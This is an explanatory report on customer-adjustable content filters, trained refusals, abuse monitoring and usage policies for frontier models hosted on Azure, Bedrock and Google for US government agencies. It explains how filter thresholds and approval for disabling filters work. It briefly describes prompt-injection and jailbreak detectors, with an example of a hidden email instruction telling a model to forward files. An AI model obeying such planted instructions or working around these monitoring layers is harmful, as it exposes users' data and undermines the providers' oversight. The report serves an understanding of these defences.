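# Customer-adjustable content filters on cloud-hosted frontier models for government users

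## Where a refusal can come from in a cloud-hosted model

In a cloud AI service, a content filter is a separate classifier that checks the text going into a model and the text coming out, and can block either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run these filters alongside the models they host. Microsoft and Amazon also call them guardrails. US government agencies have used frontier models (the most capable on the market) through these platforms since 2023. Some agencies can weaken the filters or get permission to turn them off.

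A request can fail in several places besides the filter. The developer has trained the model to decline some requests regardless of the filter settings. The agency's own software may rule out certain topics, and the platform may later suspend an account whose traffic looks like misuse. A user who gets "I can't help with that" often can't tell which of these happened, so they don't know whom to ask for a change.

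### Developer, platform, customer

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. A cloud platform runs a copy of it in its data centres and sells access. The government customer builds an application that uses the model, or pays a contractor to build one. Google fills the first two roles when it hosts its own Gemini models.

The developer of a cloud-hosted model often has no role in running the service. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models inside Azure, its cloud, and does not make customers' prompts or answers available to OpenAI. Microsoft also provides its own filters and abuse detection for those models, so an agency with a complaint about a filter on Azure needs to contact Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

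The developer has even less access to its model on classified networks. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic said it can't manipulate its model Claude on those networks, Newsday (2026) reported. Anthropic was in a lawsuit against the government and had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits how these networks work.

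### Government clouds and their authorisation levels

A government cloud is a set of data centre regions that the provider keeps separate from its commercial cloud and that the government has authorised for its data, in some cases for classified data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has one for unclassified work, AWS GovCloud, with two regions. Both offer Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts AI models. AWS lists government approvals for each model, so an agency has to check the model as well as the platform.

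The most relevant security designation for civilian agencies is FedRAMP High. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Its 2026 rules renamed High as Class D and replaced the word "authorization" with "certification", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Older documents, and most people, still use "High". The law firm describes the classes as levels of security, but FedRAMP rejects that reading and says a class indicates how much information the provider has supplied for assessment. Each agency still decides whether to permit use of a certified service, a decision called the "authorization to operate".

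The Pentagon adds its own scale of Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 2 covers information that needs little secrecy. Above it:

- Impact Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, meaning data that is not secret but that agencies must protect.
- Impact Level 5 is for controlled information that needs more protection, and for unclassified national security systems. Microsoft notes that the provider must physically separate these customers from any outside the federal government, and may give access only to employees who are US citizens.
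- Impact Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. The cloud must run on dedicated infrastructure that connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.
- Top Secret lies outside the scale. DISA's guide stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies.

These grades all concern how data is protected, not what a model may answer, so a high authorisation level does not by itself mean weaker filters.

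### One request, from the analyst and back

Suppose an analyst at a federal agency pastes threatening letters into an internal tool and asks for a summary of who is threatening whom.

**The application's instructions.** Before a request leaves the agency, the tool attaches a system message, which contains standing instructions on the tool's purpose and how the model should behave. The agency or its contractor writes this message and can change it at any time. Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms* lists the system message as one of four layers of protection, alongside the model, the safety system around it and the design of the user's screen. Microsoft counts the model and the safety system as platform layers, so whoever builds the application is responsible for the other two.

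If the system message restricts the tool to procurement questions, an analyst who asks about threatening letters will probably get a polite reply that they are out of scope. The model writes that reply, so it looks just like a refusal that comes from training. Only someone who can read the system message can tell which it is.

**The input filter.** Next the prompt reaches the platform's classifiers. Microsoft's check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other things. They are likely to flag letters full of death threats as violent, even if the analyst has a proper reason for submitting them. If the classifier's result exceeds the threshold set for that customer, the platform blocks the request at this stage.

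When a filter blocks a request, the response depends on the platform. On Azure, the application receives an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request, with the label "content_filter". Microsoft's *Content filtering* also shows a fuller version that names the categories responsible. The application's programmers decide what the user sees, which may be a clear explanation or "something went wrong".

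When a guardrail blocks a request, Amazon returns a message that the customer wrote in advance. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a filter that blocks a request for a heavy metal playlist and returns "Sorry, I can't answer questions about heavy metal music." The model never ran, although the message sounds like a chatbot declining. The record behind the message gives the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" and a count of zero tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

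The platform builds the filter, and the customer can adjust it within the platform's limits, though the analyst almost certainly can't. On Azure, adjusting the filter requires an account owner's role or something close to it. Microsoft also lets a customer's administrators set minimum controls for every model deployment under a subscription. The customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

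If the letters pass the input filter, the model processes them but may still decline the request. This is a **trained refusal**, a tendency to decline that the developer trains into the model. It appears as ordinary prose, with an apology and perhaps a reason or an offer to help with something else, so the software around the model registers a normal, completed answer. A deflection, which avoids the request without openly refusing it, is even harder to spot. The analyst might get three paragraphs of general advice on handling threats and no summary.

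Changing this layer requires changing the model. The developer can retrain it or release another version, and the customer can switch to a different model. Some customers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. But Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers against thresholds that customers can't modify, and records each model as deployable or not.

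*Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a complaint on a Microsoft support forum, illustrates how hard it can be to trace a refusal to its source. The user had set the violence and self-harm filters to their least restrictive ordinary setting but still got "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request" when the application tried to book medical appointments. One volunteer blamed a built-in safety layer that customers can't configure. A Microsoft moderator thought the newer model was stricter than its predecessors, but also recommended applying to have the filters disabled. Moving the deployment to another Azure region fixed the problem, which would be odd if training were the cause, since the same version of a model should refuse in both regions. This is only one user's report, but the wording of the refusal wasn't enough to identify the layer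 responsible, and nobody on the thread established which one it was.

**The developer's own classifiers.** Some developers run their own classifiers on their models, as Anthropic does on several recent Claude models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when one of these classifiers stops a request, the application gets a successful reply, not an error. The reply has the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category such as "cyber". It contains no text if the stop comes before the model has written anything. Anthropic warns programmers that the application has to supply the words the user sees. It also acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category, and suggests sending the request to another Claude model.

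A model developer's classifiers are easy to confuse with the platform's. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes the classifier that Google runs for images of child sexual abuse from the filters that Anthropic ships with its Claude models. An agency that can change Google's settings may not be able to change Anthropic's filters.

A refusal can also come from the output filter, which checks the answer after the model has written it. If an analyst asks for a summary of death threats, the platform's classifiers may block an accurate summary because it repeats the threats. When Azure blocks an answer, it gives "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended and normally returns no text. If the application displays answers as the model writes them, the text breaks off partway. Amazon replaces the answer with a stock message written by the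 customer, separate from the one for blocked prompts. In either case, the analyst may well conclude that the model refused, even though it complied.

Amazon's "guardrail_intervened" code also appears when the filter has only masked a name or an email address in an otherwise complete answer, so a programmer who counts every such code as a refusal will count too many. The people who can change the input filter can also change the output filter, and a customer can make one strict and the other loose.

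**Abuse monitoring.** Abuse monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's traffic, and may flag a request the model has already answered. It is separate from the blocking of single requests. Microsoft scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether it seems deliberate. Repeated attempts to trick the model out of its rules count as a sign of intent. Another AI model may review flagged text, and authorised Microsoft employees may review unclear cases. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain, and can suspend them. This is a real concern for government agencies, because an office that processes threats all day will produce plenty of flagged text for innocent reasons.

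Nothing appears on the analyst's screen while this goes on. The first visible sign may be that the tool stops working for everyone.

The platform builds and runs the monitoring, and a customer can only ask for changes. Microsoft takes separate applications for modified filters and modified abuse monitoring, so approval for one does not include the other. If a customer has modified monitoring, Microsoft does not store their prompts for human review, though it may still review their traffic automatically. Amazon's practice varies by model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days by default, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon does not share the retained text with the model's developer.

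### Why turning off the filter leaves the model's refusals in place

A filter classifier and a trained refusal can produce the same message on a screen, but the classifier sits outside the model. It assigns text to a category and estimates how severe the content is, or how likely it is to be harmful, and ordinary software compares that estimate with a threshold. Raising the threshold takes a moment, anyone with the right account role can undo it, and the model stays the same. Google Cloud describes filters as a barrier but says "they don't directly influence the model's behavior".

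A trained refusal comes from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how it responds to an input. One common way to train refusals is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for GPT-4. People compare or rate answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind they preferred more likely. If they prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for a nerve agent, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and similar ones, some of which will be legitimate. The platform's settings page has no switch for trained refusals because the same weights produce both the refusals and the model's other answers.

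The content filter is separate from the model's trained refusals. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still goes through unfiltered, and the answer comes back with an error note. The model responds as it otherwise would, including any refusals it was trained to make. Those refusals also remain when a customer with permission turns the filter off.

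With every filter off, the analyst's letters will reach the model, but the model may still decline to summarise them. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* tells public-sector customers that refusals vary between model families and even between versions of one model. Conversely, if a developer trained a model that refuses almost nothing, an agency using it behind an unchanged Azure filter would still get HTTP 400 errors.

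### Usage policies

A usage policy is a developer's or platform's written rules on what customers may do with a model. Unlike everything above, it forbids a use without blocking it. If an agency asks for help with a kind of surveillance the policy rules out, the request may pass every filter and the model may answer in full. The agency has then broken the terms, and the developer or platform can issue a warning, suspend the account or send a lawyer's letter. Classifiers also sometimes block uses that the policy allows, such as the analyst's summary.

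Companies turn some of their rules into technical barriers. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing AI models, and one of its classifiers screens for requests that could help with that. But companies can't do this for every rule. Rules about a user's purpose are especially hard to automate, since a police analyst and a stalker may send identical requests.

The company that wrote a policy can amend it or grant an exception without any engineering, although AWS warns that some developers' restrictions are absolute. Permission to change a filter does not exempt a customer from the policy. Microsoft holds every customer to its code of conduct, including agencies that have turned off all their filters on Azure.

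## 2023 to 2024: Microsoft's default filters and the application to switch them off

Microsoft opened OpenAI's models to US government customers on June 7, 2023. Its announcement, *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023), covered GPT-4, GPT-3 and the embedding models that turn text into numbers for search. Federal, state and local agencies and their partners could apply for access.

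The models did not yet run in Azure Government, Microsoft's government cloud. An agency kept its application and data there, and the application sent each prompt over Microsoft's private network to a model in the commercial cloud. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) described the same arrangement and called it the first known effort by a major company to make chatbot technology widely available to the US government.

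Under this arrangement, government prompts entered a commercial cloud where Microsoft might log them. Microsoft recommended in its post that government customers use a single online form to apply to modify both "content filters and data logging", so that no logs would exist on the commercial side. (Microsoft edited the post in June 2025, so the wording may not be the original.) Microsoft gave secrecy as the reason and did not suggest that agencies needed the model to answer more freely. Still, an agency that followed Microsoft's blueprint would have asked for control over its filters as part of the initial set-up.

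The service moved into Azure Government itself on February 6, 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* (2024). At first it was only for unclassified work, and Microsoft was still applying for FedRAMP High. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that DISA had authorised the service at Impact Level 6, so it was now approved for every US government classification level. By 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 among the models available in Azure Government.

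Agencies first had to request access through Microsoft's form, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*. Customers must register every use case and may pursue only those listed on the form. Microsoft gives two possible reasons for denying a request, which are that the customer is ineligible or applied from a personal email address. Once an agency had access, its filters were on by default, as they were for commercial customers.

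### OpenAI's ban on military use

For the first seven months of this period, OpenAI's own usage policy barred military use. Until January 10, 2024, it banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still forbade using the service to harm people or develop weapons, but dropped the general ban on military work.

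At least one Pentagon office planned to use the models while the ban was in force. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed to Bloomberg in June 2023 that the centre would experiment with the models through Azure. DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon's technical information* cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that the centre was working with Microsoft to learn more from its research data, and that the department was in a "discovery phase" with the technology. Because both reports describe plans, they make it likely, but not certain, that someone at the Pentagon ran prompts through an OpenAI model before January 2024.

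It's also debatable whether the centre's work would have broken the rule. According to The Intercept, the ban seemed to rule out any official use by a military. But OpenAI had listed military use under activity with a high risk of physical harm, and summarising research papers carries little such risk.

A proposal from October 2023 was much harder to reconcile with the ban. At a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles, a Microsoft employee presented a slide on using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a fight and direct fire. The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on the website of Alethia Labs, a consultancy that helps the government buy technology. Microsoft told The Intercept that the idea had not been used, and that Microsoft's usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through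 a contract with Microsoft (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024).

OpenAI's response was less clear. Its spokesperson said that OpenAI had no part in the presentation and had sold no tools to the Pentagon, but also cited OpenAI's own prohibition on using its tools to develop weapons, which implied that the prohibition was still relevant.

The first confirmed purchase of OpenAI's tools for a combatant command came in September 2024, when US Africa Command obtained approval to buy Azure services, including those tools, for less than $15 million. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). The general ban had ended by then, so this purchase did not test it.

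According to Microsoft, customers who bought OpenAI's models through Azure had to follow Microsoft's policy, not OpenAI's. This is based on a statement to a reporter, and the terms of the contract between the two companies might be more complicated. But OpenAI would have struggled to enforce its own ban among Azure customers anyway, because Microsoft did not pass their prompts to it. Microsoft controlled both the rules for these customers and the filters on their prompts.

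### What the filter scores

The filter's classifiers come from a Microsoft product called Azure AI Content Safety. They read each prompt and each answer, and grade it as safe, low, medium or high in four categories:

- Hate covers attacks on people for traits such as race, religion or disability, and also general harassment.
- Sexual content ranges from vulgar language to child abuse.
- Violence includes physical harm, threats, weapons, stalking and terrorism.
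- Self-harm includes suicide and eating disorders.

Violence is the category most likely to cause problems for a defence or police user. Microsoft rates violent terms as safe in contexts such as news, history and official statistics. The low severity level covers fictional fights, people's own experiences of violence, and low-intensity mentions of death. The medium level covers graphic descriptions, threats, and references to terrorist groups and events "without endorsement or glorification", so a text can be rated medium even if it condemns the attack it describes. The high level covers propaganda, attack plans and instructions for recruiting extremists.

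These definitions overlap. History is a safe context, for example, but historical references to genocide are medium, so a history of a genocide fits both definitions and the classifier must assign it one grade. The definition of high may also cover more legitimate work than one would expect, because it includes texts that "provide information on" the "leaders and members" of terrorist and violent extremist groups. If the classifier applies that literally, it would give an ordinary intelligence profile of such a group the same grade as the group's own propaganda.

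The filter defines severity levels separately for images. It rates combat practice as safe, a weapon in use against a target as medium, and graphic injuries as high. An office that reviews battlefield photographs would therefore trigger the filter quite often.

Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says that they can work in many other languages, but that accuracy may vary. The list does not include Arabic, Russian, Persian or Korean, which US intelligence analysts often read.

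The customer sets a severity threshold, and the filter blocks content graded at or above it. The default threshold is medium, so the filter blocks content graded medium or high and allows content graded low or safe. With Amazon's filters, the customer instead sets how confident the classifier must be that content is harmful.

Azure has separate thresholds for prompts and answers in each of four content categories, eight in all. An agency can relax the violence filter without changing the one for sexual content.

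A threshold of "low" blocks the most content, because it covers everything of low severity and above, while "high" blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft's 2026 documentation describes both settings correctly, but beside those descriptions it labels low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive". An administrator who relies on the labels could tighten the filter while trying to loosen it.

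The filter can also run in **annotate only** mode, in which its classifiers grade text without blocking it. The application receives these grades, called annotations, along with the model's answer. The agency's programmers decide how to use them, and might log them, show the user a warning or do nothing.

### An invented example: the checkpoint report

This hypothetical example uses real filter settings. An analyst at a federal agency has a two-page report on an attack at a border checkpoint, in which members of an extremist group drove a truck into the barrier and shot four guards. The report describes the attack and the injuries neutrally, and the analyst asks the model for a timeline. The classifier grades the report medium for violence and safe in every other category, which fits Microsoft's definitions.

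At the default threshold, the filter blocks the prompt and the application gets the usual "content_filter" error. The model never receives the report, so rewording the request or using a more permissive model is unlikely to help.

If the agency's administrator has set the filter to block only high-severity content, the report gets through and the model writes a timeline, unless it refuses. The output filter then checks the timeline separately. A timeline of four killings is itself likely to score medium, so the filter will probably block it if the administrator relaxed the setting for prompts but forgot the one for answers.

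In annotate-only mode, the report and the timeline both go through, and the application receives a medium violence score for each. If the filter and its annotations are off, both still go through, but the application receives no scores. The model can still decline in either case.

Now suppose the analyst adds an annex that names the group's leaders and explains how it recruits. The classifier raises the grade to high. The high-only threshold allowed the original report but blocks this version, and the agency has no looser threshold available.

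| Setting for violence | Original report (medium) | Report with annex (high) | Who may choose the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and above | Blocked | Blocked | Any customer |
| Medium and above (default) | Blocked | Blocked | Any customer |
| High only | Reaches the model | Blocked | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Reaches the model, with scores | Reaches the model, with scores | Approved customers, under the late-2024 rule |
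| Off | Reaches the model, without scores | Reaches the model, without scores | Approved customers |

Approval for modified filtering matters in cases like the annex. An agency whose material mostly scores medium can manage without Microsoft's permission if its administrators know about the high-only setting, but one that works on extremist propaganda or attack planning probably needs it.

### Detectors for attacks and copied text

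Azure also has optional detectors that return a yes or no instead of a severity level. Any customer may turn these on or off without approval.

Two of the filters, called Prompt Shields, check for attempts to manipulate the model. One checks for direct attacks, or jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get the model to break its rules. The other checks for indirect attacks, which are instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, such as a line in an email telling the model to forward the user's files. The second detector requires the application to format documents in a particular way so that the detector can distinguish them from the user's own words.

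Another two filters check only the model's answers for protected material. One blocks known text such as song lyrics and recipes, and the other detects code that matches public sources. An agency that turns them off may lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, because Microsoft requires some detectors to be on for certain uses.

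Blocklists are simpler than classifiers. They block particular words or phrases, however the classifiers rate the rest of the text. A neutral report that names a weapon or an armed group can therefore be blocked if that name is also a listed word.

The optional detectors were off by default in early 2024, according to an earlier version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. By early 2025 they were on by default, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. In between, Microsoft published a version with "off by default" in the introduction but "On" in the table below it. Two agencies that set up the same model a year apart could therefore have had different protections without choosing them.

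By 2026 Microsoft had extended the system to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine or a database. In a preview version, the filter can check what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns. An agent inherits its model's filter settings unless someone assigns it separate ones, which completely override the model's. An agency could therefore relax the filter on its model and still have an agent block the same reports. Annotate-only mode isn't available for agents, so a filter that detects something in an agent's traffic has to block it.

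### What a customer can change alone

An administrator can change a threshold without Microsoft's approval by creating a named set of filter settings and attaching it to a deployment, which is one running copy of a model for one customer. Microsoft explains that the current procedure also works through its programming interface, where one property of the deployment specifies which settings to use.

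An agency can keep several sets of filter settings for users with different needs. It might block only high-severity violent content on its threat analysts' tool and leave the public chatbot on its website at the default.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, were exceptions in late 2024. Customers could not configure the filters for these models at all, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. An agency that moved to them for better analysis would have lost any filter adjustments it had made.

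### Applying for modified filtering

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn filters off, either fully or partly. For example, a customer could turn off the violence filter but keep blocking the other three categories, which would suit the checkpoint analyst. The late-2024 rules also required approval for annotate-only mode, which blocks nothing.

In *How to Disable Content Filter in Azure OpenAI Resource* (ManoharLakkoju, 2024), a Microsoft moderator explained that the customer submits the application form, waits for approval, and receives confirmation that the settings are unlocked. The customer's own administrator, not Microsoft, then turns the filters off and can later turn them back on. Azure Government customers have a separate form, which Microsoft still linked to in 2026.

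Approval is harder to get, because the ordinary application is open only to "managed" customers, who have a Microsoft account team, or to customers under what Microsoft calls an eligible program. Several people outside government have described being rejected. In *Request for modified content filters in Azure*, Michelle (2024) wanted to process surgeons' reports, which the filter kept blocking for their graphic detail. Microsoft rejected the application with the reason "Unmanaged". In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, nonplasmic (2025) reports also being turned down after asking to remove the filters completely because they were too strict.

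*Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes the experience of Bell's start-up, which handled sensitive material. The company had set its filter to block only high-severity content, but the filter still blocked a prompt that looked harmless to its staff, even after they removed anything that might be misread. In May 2026, Microsoft denied the company's application for modified filters, again giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

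That reason concerns the applicant's relationship with Microsoft and doesn't show whether the proposed use was acceptable. A surgeon's reports might well have passed a review of their purpose, but "Unmanaged" status seems to have been enough for Microsoft to reject the application.

Microsoft has also given conflicting advice about how to become a managed customer. Microsoft said in its documentation in 2024, and again in late 2025, that this was not possible "at this time". But in June 2025 a Microsoft moderator told an applicant to contact the sales team about it (*Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, 2025).

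None of these applicants was a government agency. A large federal department probably has an account team already, so the managed-customer rule would be less of an obstacle there than for a start-up. A county sheriff's office might find the rule harder to meet. Microsoft's public pages don't make clear whether the rule applies in the same way to the Azure Government form.

Microsoft publishes who may apply but not how it decides. It mentions "additional requirements" without listing them, and doesn't name the eligible programs. Nor has it published how many government customers have applied, how many it has approved, or what reasons they gave. Outsiders can find out that an agency is allowed to ask for unfiltered access, but usually not whether the agency has received it.

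### How the rules have moved since 2023

In the service's first year, even modest changes seem to have needed permission. 9 Spl (2023) complained in June 2023, in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, that the filter was blocking unremarkable survey responses, and a Microsoft employee replied with a form to fill in. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s content management policy triggered wrongly*, quoted Microsoft support advice that customers needed approval to turn filters off or even to set the threshold to high only. The advice is undated but appears to come from this early period.

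By 2024 any customer could choose the "high only" setting. This was the largest change to the filter rules of the period, but it gets little attention because it appeared as an ordinary edit to a documentation page. The checkpoint analyst's agency would previously have had to apply to Microsoft before the model could read the original report, whereas under the new rule an administrator could change the setting in a few minutes.

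Microsoft also loosened access to the service. In mid-2024, every customer had to register, attest to each intended use and stay within those uses, according to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*. Customers with modified filters faced further restrictions on use. By June 2026, according to Microsoft, most commercial customers had to register only if they wanted a model under special restrictions or changes to filtering or monitoring.

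As of June 2026, any customer could set the filters' thresholds, but customers still needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

Annotate-only mode is the one setting whose approval requirement has become unclear. Microsoft's 2026 pages list "annotate" as an ordinary choice for models, next to "annotate and block", but do not say whether it still needs approval for violence and the other harm categories. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* confirms that annotations remain available where blocking is off. It would be surprising if Microsoft had opened annotate-only mode to everyone, since an agency that uses it has in effect stopped filtering, but an agency should ask Microsoft before relying on it.

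### The separate application for abuse monitoring

In 2023 Microsoft's government blueprint used one form for filters and data logging together. Microsoft later split it into two applications.

An agency applies for modified filters when the default filter interferes with its work. It applies for modified monitoring when it doesn't want Microsoft's employees to read its prompts, or has no legal right to let them. Microsoft offers modified monitoring to customers who have highly sensitive or confidential data and meet its eligibility criteria. It warns that it may detect misuse less accurately without human review, and that customers should be ready to respond to its notices to avoid an interruption. The conditions for turning monitoring off may be stricter for some advanced models.

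If the checkpoint analyst's office worked in the commercial cloud and got permission only to turn off the violence filter, its reports would reach the model but could still count against the office in monitoring.

Microsoft stated in its 2025 documentation that not all abuse monitoring features run in Azure Government, and that customers there are responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and deal with misuse. Content filtering stayed on by default. Microsoft didn't list the missing features, but human review of stored prompts is probably one of them, because Microsoft said that no Azure OpenAI feature in Azure Government stored customer data at rest.

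This shifts most of the work of catching misuse onto an agency that has its filters off. If an employee used the checkpoint tool to plan an attack instead of studying one, the model might refuse. If it didn't, the platform might not detect the misuse, and the agency would have to find it in its own records.

Annotate-only mode would help because the agency could log the scores and investigate any user whose prompts suddenly changed. An agency that also turns off annotations has to build another way to spot the problem. Microsoft doesn't define "reasonable" measures, and its 2026 page on Azure Government models doesn't mention abuse monitoring, so it's unclear whether the same division of labour still applies.

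## 2024 to 2025: Amazon and Google make filtering a customer setting

Microsoft filters every customer's traffic by default and lets approved customers opt out. On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, customers who want a content filter have to set one up, and Google supplies its recent Gemini models with their adjustable filters off. An agency that moves from Azure to either platform therefore loses most of the filtering that it would have needed Microsoft's permission to remove.

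### Creating a guardrail

Amazon calls its filtering product Bedrock Guardrails. A guardrail is a saved set of filters that belongs to the customer's account, and one account can hold several for different applications. According to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, it must contain at least one filter and the messages that users see when it blocks a prompt or an answer. The customer experiments with a draft and then saves a numbered version. The application's programmers attach the guardrail by putting its ID and version number in each call to the model, as AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes.

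All the filters in a guardrail check the prompt at once. If any of them blocks it, Bedrock returns the customer's message and discards the model's run. Otherwise, the filters check the model's answer. They do not check the reasoning that some models write before answering.

Amazon charges an agency for each type of filter in its guardrail. It also periodically updates the classifiers behind the filters, and the updates take effect automatically, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A filter could therefore block a report that it allowed a month earlier, even if the agency hadn't changed any settings. AWS advises customers to keep testing their guardrails.

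### Model calls without a guardrail

If the programmers leave out the guardrail's ID, "no guardrail is applied to the invocation", according to *InvokeModel*, AWS's reference page for the basic command that runs a model. Bedrock has no default filter for violence, hate or sexual content, so the analyst's threatening letters would reach the model unfiltered.

The model's trained refusals would still apply, and so might any classifiers the developer runs. Bedrock's abuse detection also covers these calls, and one part of it can block a request. If it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, the application may get an HTTP 400 error, and AWS may review the image and report it to the authorities. AWS describes no setting that turns this check off.

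The rest of abuse detection happens after the fact. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer uses Bedrock. It can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or doesn't reply. An agency could therefore lose its tool if that email goes to a contractor who has left.

Customers need Amazon's agreement to change how long it keeps their data. When a classifier flags traffic to most of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, but eligible customers can ask their account team for zero retention. Until December 31, 2026, AWS also exempts customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards scheme from its retention of Claude Fable traffic. These exemptions don't affect what the model answers. The rules may differ between AWS regions.

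### Six categories and four strengths

Amazon's content filters cover six categories:

- Hate covers attacks on people for traits such as race, religion or disability.
- Insults include mockery and bullying.
- Sexual content covers sexual interest, activity or arousal.
- Violence is language that glorifies physical harm or threatens it.
- Misconduct is a separate category for wrongdoing.
- Prompt attacks are attempts to get round the model's instructions, including jailbreaks.

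Unlike Azure, Amazon has no separate category for self-harm.

For each category, the classifier reports how confident it is that a text belongs there, as none, low, medium or high. A single sentence can be high for hate, medium for violence and low for insults. The customer then chooses a filter strength for each category, which determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* sets out the four strengths:

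| Filter strength | Classifier's confidence: none | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Low | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Medium | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| High | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The customer sets prompts and answers separately, as on Azure.

A customer can also set a filter to detect content without blocking it. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, which lists the options for programmers, gives each filter an action of either "BLOCK" or "NONE". With "NONE", the classifier examines the text and records its findings in a log called the trace, but the text goes through. This is easy to confuse with a strength of none, which turns the filtering off. The customer can also disable the check on prompts or answers, in which case Amazon doesn't charge for it and no result from it appears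 in the response.

Bedrock's report-only action is roughly equivalent to Azure's annotate-only mode. Microsoft's late-2024 rules required approval for annotate-only mode, but any administrator with access to the Bedrock guardrail can choose the report-only action.

### Confidence and severity

Amazon's strength setting resembles Azure's severity threshold, but it is based on how likely the content is to be harmful, whereas Azure's is based on how harmful it is.

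A letter that reads "next time I see you I'll slap you" makes a minor but clear threat. Amazon's classifier should be highly confident that it is violent, so the filter would block it at every strength except none. Azure would probably grade the same letter low or medium severity, and an administrator could let it through by choosing to block only high-severity content. An intercepted message might be a coded order to bomb an embassy, or it might be about a wedding. The content is very severe if the first reading is right, but a classifier can't be sure, so Amazon's filter would probably allow it at low strength.

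Offices that handle threats can often use the loosest ordinary setting on Azure. On Bedrock, the loosest setting that blocks anything still blocks the clearest threats, which are most of what such an office reads. Its administrator will probably have to set the violence filter to none or to report only, at least for prompts.

The checkpoint report might be more likely to pass the filter on Bedrock than on Azure. Microsoft's medium grade covers even neutral references to terrorism, whereas Amazon's definition of violence requires glorification or a threat, and the report contains neither. The agency would have to test whether Amazon's classifier matches that definition in practice.

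The two companies' labels also have opposite meanings. "Low" blocks the least on Amazon and the most on Azure, so an administrator who copies settings from one platform to the other will get the reverse of what they wanted.

Amazon has since made the distinction less clear with a newer tool that only detects. The customer's application sends it text, gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each check, and determines what to do next. For content filters, AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* calls that number a "severityScore". The customer alone sets the threshold, but AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists only seven regions for the tool, none of them in GovCloud.

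### Denied topics and other filters

Denied topics let a customer block subjects that aren't harmful in themselves. The customer describes the topic in ordinary language, and a classifier detects it in prompts and answers. Amazon's example is a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss illegal investment advice. A sheriff's office might set its public chatbot to block questions about open cases.

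If a department defines a denied topic too broadly, its analysts may blame the model for refusals that only the department's IT office can fix.

Word filters work like Azure's blocklists. They include a ready-made profanity list, and customers can add their own terms. Other filters block or mask personal information, or check answers against source documents and logical rules to catch invented facts.

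If the customer has turned on logging, any text that a filter blocks still appears in plain form in Bedrock's logs. An agency that filters out personal information for privacy reasons may therefore still have that information in its logs.

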